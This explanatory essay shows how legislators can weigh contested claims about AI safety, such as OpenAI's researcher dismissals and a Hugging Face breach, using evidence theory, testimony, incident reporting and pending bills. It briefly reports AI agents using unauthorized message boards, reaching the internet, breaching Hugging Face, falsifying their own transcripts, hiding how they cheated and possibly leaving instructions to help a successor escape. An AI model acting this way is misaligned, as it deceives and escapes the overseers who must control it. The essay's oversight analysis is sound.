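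In Casar's October letter, the lawmakers asked Altman to answer the questions and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI should find that promise easy to make if its account of the dismissals is true, provided it could still dismiss people who leak other secrets. The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to wait for independent oversight before resuming work on its most capable models, which Constantin says it had paused. Waiting could be a heavy burden, but the case for it rests mainly on what the models did to Hugging Face, so a legislator's opinion of the pause should not depend much on why OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

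### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count one source several times. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all reported the dismissals in the first days of October, but *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that all four relied on The Wall Street Journal. The twenty signatures on the House letter aren't twenty pieces of evidence either, since the signatories were asking OpenAI what had happened. The researchers' joint letter has three signatories, but each witnessed mainly their own dismissal, so it contains one account of each dismissal rather than three accounts of the same event.

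People also mistake silence for proof. OpenAI's refusal to give details looks suspicious to people who already distrust it, but an employer with a strong case might also refuse, either for fear of a lawsuit or to protect the details themselves. Similarly, the researchers' letter doesn't include the reason OpenAI gave Balesni. A hostile reader could hold that against them, but OpenAI may not have given him one.

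The last mistake is to reach a verdict when the evidence justifies only an inquiry. The House Democrats wrote in their letter that OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". This accepts the researchers' account of why OpenAI dismissed them and comes close to accepting OpenAI's account of what they did, although the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. The letter's 11 sets of questions fit the evidence better.

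## Obtain better evidence: what legislators can do

Journalists and the public mostly have to judge a dispute on whatever evidence the parties release. Legislators can get better evidence by punishing false statements, demanding documents, protecting employees who speak up and paying people to check what a company says. Political scientists and economists have studied when such measures let people learn from someone who has a reason to mislead them.

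### When a listener can believe an interested speaker

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modeled this problem in a 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*. A listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may be lying, says which is better. The listener is unsure what the speaker knows or wants. Lupia (2004), in *Democratic Dilemma*, summarizes the result. Without outside pressure, the speaker can persuade the listener only if the listener thinks that they have common interests and that the speaker knows the answer. But a chance of verification, a penalty for lying, or visible effort or expense by the speaker can make up for a lack of common interests. Jurors can therefore believe witnesses they have never met, because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and the state can prosecute them for perjury.

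Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by having people bet on coin tosses they couldn't see, after hearing from someone who might have seen them. Listeners mostly followed a speaker who earned money when the listeners guessed right, and mostly ignored one who earned money when they guessed wrong. They began to trust the second kind of speaker when the experimenters added a large enough penalty for lying or a high enough chance of verification. In *Closing the Gap* (2009), Cheryl Boudreau replaced the coin tosses with math problems and found that advice from someone with a good reason to be honest helped people who were bad at math do about as well as people who were good at it.

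The penalty has to be large enough. If a speaker would gain G from a lie, and would pay a penalty F with probability q, lying doesn't pay when:

q × F > G

Suppose a company could earn $30 million by lying about its tests to launch early, with a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

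Penalties also can't make a speaker better informed. An executive who believes an inaccurate briefing will repeat it under oath. Persuasion also depends on what the listener thinks the speaker wants, so a legislator who wrongly assumes that a campaigner or a company shares the public's interests will trust them too much.

### Learning from what a company leaves out

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows that a skeptical listener can sometimes learn everything from a speaker who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. The listener does this by assuming the worst about anything left out.

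Suppose a company has tested a model for 0, 10, 20 or 30 days, and a legislator thinks all four are equally likely. The company wants to look as careful as possible. It can show its testing logs or withhold them, but it can't forge them.

- If the legislator took silence to mean the average of 15 days, a company that had tested for 20 or 30 days would show its logs.
- Silence would then come only from companies with 0 or 10 days, which average 5, so the company with 10 days would show its logs too.
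- Only a company that had done no testing would still be silent, and the legislator could treat silence as an admission.

This reasoning fails if companies have other reasons for silence. Suppose one company in five can't release its logs, regardless of how long it tested, because they contain security secrets. Outsiders would then infer that a silent company tested for 7.5 days on average. A company that did no testing gets credit for a week of it, and one that tested for 30 days but can't prove it looks careless. Letting an official with a security clearance read the logs in private would remove the excuse for silence and protect the honest company.

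The legislator also has to know that the logs exist and what the company wants to hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication, because one side will reveal what the other leaves out. But an engineer who had to leave the logs behind can't produce them, and neither side will volunteer a fact that embarrasses both.

Real companies can also forge evidence, but doing so takes effort. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models evidence whose difficulty to produce depends on what the person producing it actually did. A company that ran its tests already has the logs, while one that didn't would have to invent thousands of consistent entries and keep its staff quiet. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody can fake, even where it exists, is unlikely to be a legal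 system's best choice. However, AI may be making forgery easier. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, so investigators would do well to compare logs with copies that the agents could not reach.

### When to call a second expert

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) whether a second expert helps when neither can prove anything. In their model, both experts know the truth, but each wants to push the decision in some direction. If they are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. Consulting both does help when their biases are opposed, provided they aren't both extreme. Letting them rebut each other may even reveal the whole truth.

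AI companies that compete for customers can still be on the same side of a policy question. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to want to set the terms of their own oversight (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). A committee deciding who should choose a company's auditors would therefore learn little by hearing from the second chief executive as well as the first. It would learn more by hearing from the first chief executive and the engineer who resigned, then letting both speak again after they have heard each other.

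The result assumes that both experts know everything relevant. If they know different things, a second expert with the same bias can still add facts. The result also fails when both experts are extremists. If one witness would ban the model whatever the test results and the other would release it regardless, they can argue without revealing those results.

### How legislators use experts

In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness provide more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and whom they invite. The choice of witnesses therefore partly reflects what the committee's leaders wanted people to hear, so if five experts agree at a hearing, they may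 have been invited because they agree.

Officials sometimes act on good evidence. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

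Results are worse when the subject is political. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians and found that prior attitudes biased how they interpreted information, and that more evidence made the bias stronger. Democrats and Republicans increasingly differ about AI companies, so a committee that only collects more documents may end up more divided. Its members could reduce this risk by agreeing, before the documents arrive, on what would count for and against the allegation.

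Politicians also respond to knowing that their claims may be checked. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to a random selection of state legislators to remind them that fact-checkers might catch them in a falsehood. The study covered 1,169 legislators. About 1% of those who got the reminder later had the accuracy of their statements publicly challenged, compared with nearly 3% of those who didn't. Few legislators were challenged in either group, and some of those reminded may just have said less.

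### Six tools and what each improves

| Tool | What it makes more reliable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | A speaker's statements about what they saw or did | It deters only deliberate lies |
| Compelled documents | Claims about what happened and who knew | Someone may have deleted the documents |
| Mandatory incident reports | Track records | Companies may interpret "incident" narrowly |
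| Whistleblower protection | Inferences from what staff say, or don't say | Protected people can still be wrong |
| Technical staff | A committee's judgment of arguments | Experts are expensive and hard to keep |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outside assessments | They may become too friendly with the company |

**Sworn testimony.** Many committees swear in their witnesses, as a House subcommittee did at a June hearing on AI security (Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath, but prosecutions are rare. An oath is most useful when the question has a definite answer. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had told Bloomberg that the company "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to a customer suspected of diverting them to China. *The strongest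 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at a December hearing whether this was true, and said afterward that he had "demonstrably lied to Congress". Her accusation is unproven, but shipping and inspection records could test it, which no records could do for a general claim that Nvidia takes export controls seriously.

Testimony also creates a dated record of what someone thought. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi describes how Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI at one hearing, and two years later said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have honestly changed his mind, and a senator with both transcripts could ask him why.

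Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how compelled testimony can reveal where an accusation came from. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the board before it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had believed some secondhand accounts without checking them. His judgment of Altman therefore rested partly on Murati's evidence, although the two had appeared to reach their views separately.

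Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board. This is her recollection of a private conversation, but it is specific enough to check with the lawyers. Neither deposition could show whether any model was safe. Litigation is also slow, and lawyers ask what will help their client, which may not be what the public needs to know.

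It makes sense for legislators to ask a company early on to preserve documents, which might otherwise be gone by the time anyone requests them. Asking takes little effort and doesn't imply that anyone is guilty. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

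**Mandatory incident reports.** A company's safety record is hard to judge when the company chooses which incidents to report. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME after the Hugging Face breach that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. How a law defines an incident affects when a company has to report it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet, but the company didn't connect its agents with the breach until July 20. A duty to report any model that gets around a security control might have applied in May, whereas a duty to report harm to outsiders would have applied only in July.

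**Whistleblower protection** makes it safer for employees to report problems, so their silence becomes better evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a test, and 30 employees would know if it had. If fear limited each employee's chance of reporting a skipped test to 2%, there would be a 55% chance that nobody reported it, and silence would lower the legislator's estimate only to 12%. If protection raised each employee's chance to 10%, silence would lower the estimate to about 1%. This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, and that nobody would invent the allegation.

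**Technical staff.** Congress funded its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. Members now disagree about whether to learn about AI themselves. One senior House Democrat told Solender that it would be "a waste" for their staff to spend time learning extensively about AI if a select committee could do the work. A shared staff would be cheaper, but every member who relied on it would repeat its mistakes.

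The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk proposes science courts, in which randomly chosen citizens would hear experts for each side and recommend a policy. A reviewer points out in *Judging the Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the court's own staff would have to argue against the petitioners. This would guarantee the opposed experts that Krishna and Morgan recommend, but the reviewer worries that the most extreme and engaged groups might take over the procedure, or that legislators might ignore the verdict.

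**Evaluators inside companies.** An evaluator who works at the company all year can see tests that nobody planned to publish. This arrangement would be closer to the higher levels of assurance that auditors have proposed than to a six-day visit. In September, Amodei joined Altman in promising independent evaluators ongoing access. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the promises but asked whether oversight should depend on them (Carson 2026, in *The people building the most powerful AI*).

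### Laws and bills as of December 2026

SB 53 already provides weaker versions of several of these tools. AI developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Some types of incidents count only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

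The law protects employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The resigning engineer would probably qualify for protection, but a recruiter who saw the same emails might have to rely on other laws.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Writing about Hugging Face, The Next Web contrasts the United States, where a subcommittee sent a letter, with Europe, which has "a legal duty and a small office".

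The United States has no comparable federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, and would forbid them to retaliate against whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also block state laws specifically about AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that three existing state laws on advanced AI could be among those blocked.

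Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts about advanced AI as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare it with two newer proposals:

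| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions |
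| Status on December 4, 2026 | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would probably produce the best evidence, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. But most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, and by then companies may have replaced the models that worry people now. A White House body called the SI Force has acted faster, giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The seven questions to ask about any outside assessment apply to those auditors too.

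### Costs and objections

Companies have good reasons to protect some information, such as methods that defeat their safeguards and model designs that may be worth billions of dollars to a rival. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the omission as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. This is better than a complete exemption because an investigator can later check whether the explanation was honest.

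Government evaluators would add a security risk, since a spy who recruited one might learn the secrets of several companies. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting evaluators read a company's sensitive material only on that company's premises.

An evaluator can also lose independence by coming to like the people they inspect or hoping to work for them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, American regulators had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. At nuclear power plants, the government's resident inspectors can stay at one plant for only a few years. Legislators could set a similar limit for AI evaluators and require them to wait a year or two before taking a job in the industry. Such rules would make it harder to recruit people who understand advanced models, most of whom can already earn far more at an AI company.

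Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems if every report leads to a fine. American aviation regulators partly address this by often waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a program run by NASA. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report violations promptly and increase them for companies that conceal violations.

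In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park measured how much House members used 12,820 hearings to send political messages instead of gathering information. Members with less power over legislation tended to do it more. A private staff interview has no audience, but the public can't check what the witness said. A committee could get most of the benefits of both privacy and public scrutiny by interviewing witnesses in private and later publishing the transcript with any secrets removed.

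### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

Congress was asking about Hugging Face before Jacob Coxon's resignation. At the end of July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the limits of its safeguards. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

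Coxon's warning in September made the subject urgent for many members, but they wanted different responses. Solender reported calls for a special session, a mandatory kill switch, a select committee, a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The House had only four days in session left before the election. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal that would have done more to settle disputes. Senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If a company couldn't produce any, its silence would then count against it, as in the testing logs example.

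On September 16, ARI (2026) and many other advocacy groups asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. The next day, Carson published an article making much the same case. He runs ARI, so a legislator should count the two as one source. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, released a framework that included federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

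Some senators got their information in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the planned speakers. Cotra had investigated the breach and could describe what she saw. But Hinton and Tegmark have warned about AI for years, so Krishna and Morgan would probably have advised replacing one of them with a well-informed skeptic.

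### What the Senate learned about Hugging Face

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation that addressed the disputed facts more directly. He sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. International Business Times quoted passages in which he wrote that OpenAI knew about the unauthorized message boards by May, and that its leaders approved restarting the tests in July "without understanding what the agents were doing". He called this reckless. CyberScoop reported that he also accused the company of omitting important details from its technical report.

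OpenAI's own report supports much of his timeline. According to the report, a team saw the message board in late May, but the implications were not understood at the time. So the two sides mostly agree about the events and disagree about what OpenAI's leaders understood. Saying "OpenAI knew" obscures this disagreement, because one team can know something that the people approving a test do not.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. According to him, Altman declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes the testimony of five witnesses, none of whom worked for an AI developer:

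- Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that some of them spent days hiding how they had cheated.
- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluation throughout development.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about letting AI take over AI research.
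- Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended strict liability when AI agents cause deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure.
- Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos explained how AI helps attackers target water systems.

Painter's testimony was the most useful for establishing what the agents did, because METR had examined the transcripts. But no witness could say what OpenAI's leaders had understood before they approved the restart. According to Kokotajlo's prepared remarks, this was partly because METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park after a worker's death and "being blocked from asking questions" about other dinosaur escapes (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

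The Next Web argued that the useful questions were now why the tests restarted on July 8, who authorized this and who heard about the observation in May. These are good questions because the rival accounts predict different answers:

| Question | More likely if leaders were reckless | More likely if they misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Who heard about the agent seen in May? | Senior managers, with a warning about what it could mean | Only the team that saw it |
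| What did staff write before the restart? | Someone objected, and a manager overruled them | They discussed an ordinary software fault |
| What did they change on the rebuilt server? | Little, because a deadline was close | Something they expected to stop the agents |

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI's leaders were reckless. The senator also thinks there is a 50% chance that someone objected in writing if they were reckless, and a 10% chance if they weren't. Finding a written objection would raise the senator's estimate to 77%. Finding none would lower it to 27%, provided OpenAI had handed over all the relevant messages. Asking Altman at a hearing whether he takes safety seriously would leave the estimate at 40%, because he would say yes either way.

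A subpoena could compel OpenAI to answer, unlike Hawley's letter. Hashim and colleagues expect many more subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### The November warnings

On November 24, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies' most powerful models could not be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates had spoken to its reporters. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

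Senators responded mostly by demanding action. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes Bernie Sanders calling for a pause and Brian Schatz saying it is "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Of these proposals, independent examiners would help most in finding out whether the employees were right. If the possible loss were large enough, a pause might still be justified before anyone knew.

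Before the examiners arrived, senators could also have asked both companies whether anyone responsible for safety had advised in writing against releasing a particular model. If so, they could have asked which test worried that person, what managers decided and what changed afterward. Written advice against a release would have been much stronger evidence than a general report of fear. If there was none, senators would have needed to ask the safety staff in confidence whether they had felt free to write it.

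The companies' promises to slow down are easier to test. Kokotajlo told the Senate that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. He said that if the companies really slowed down, their progress toward automating AI research would slow measurably. A committee could require both companies to report these figures every quarter and have someone with access to their computers check them.
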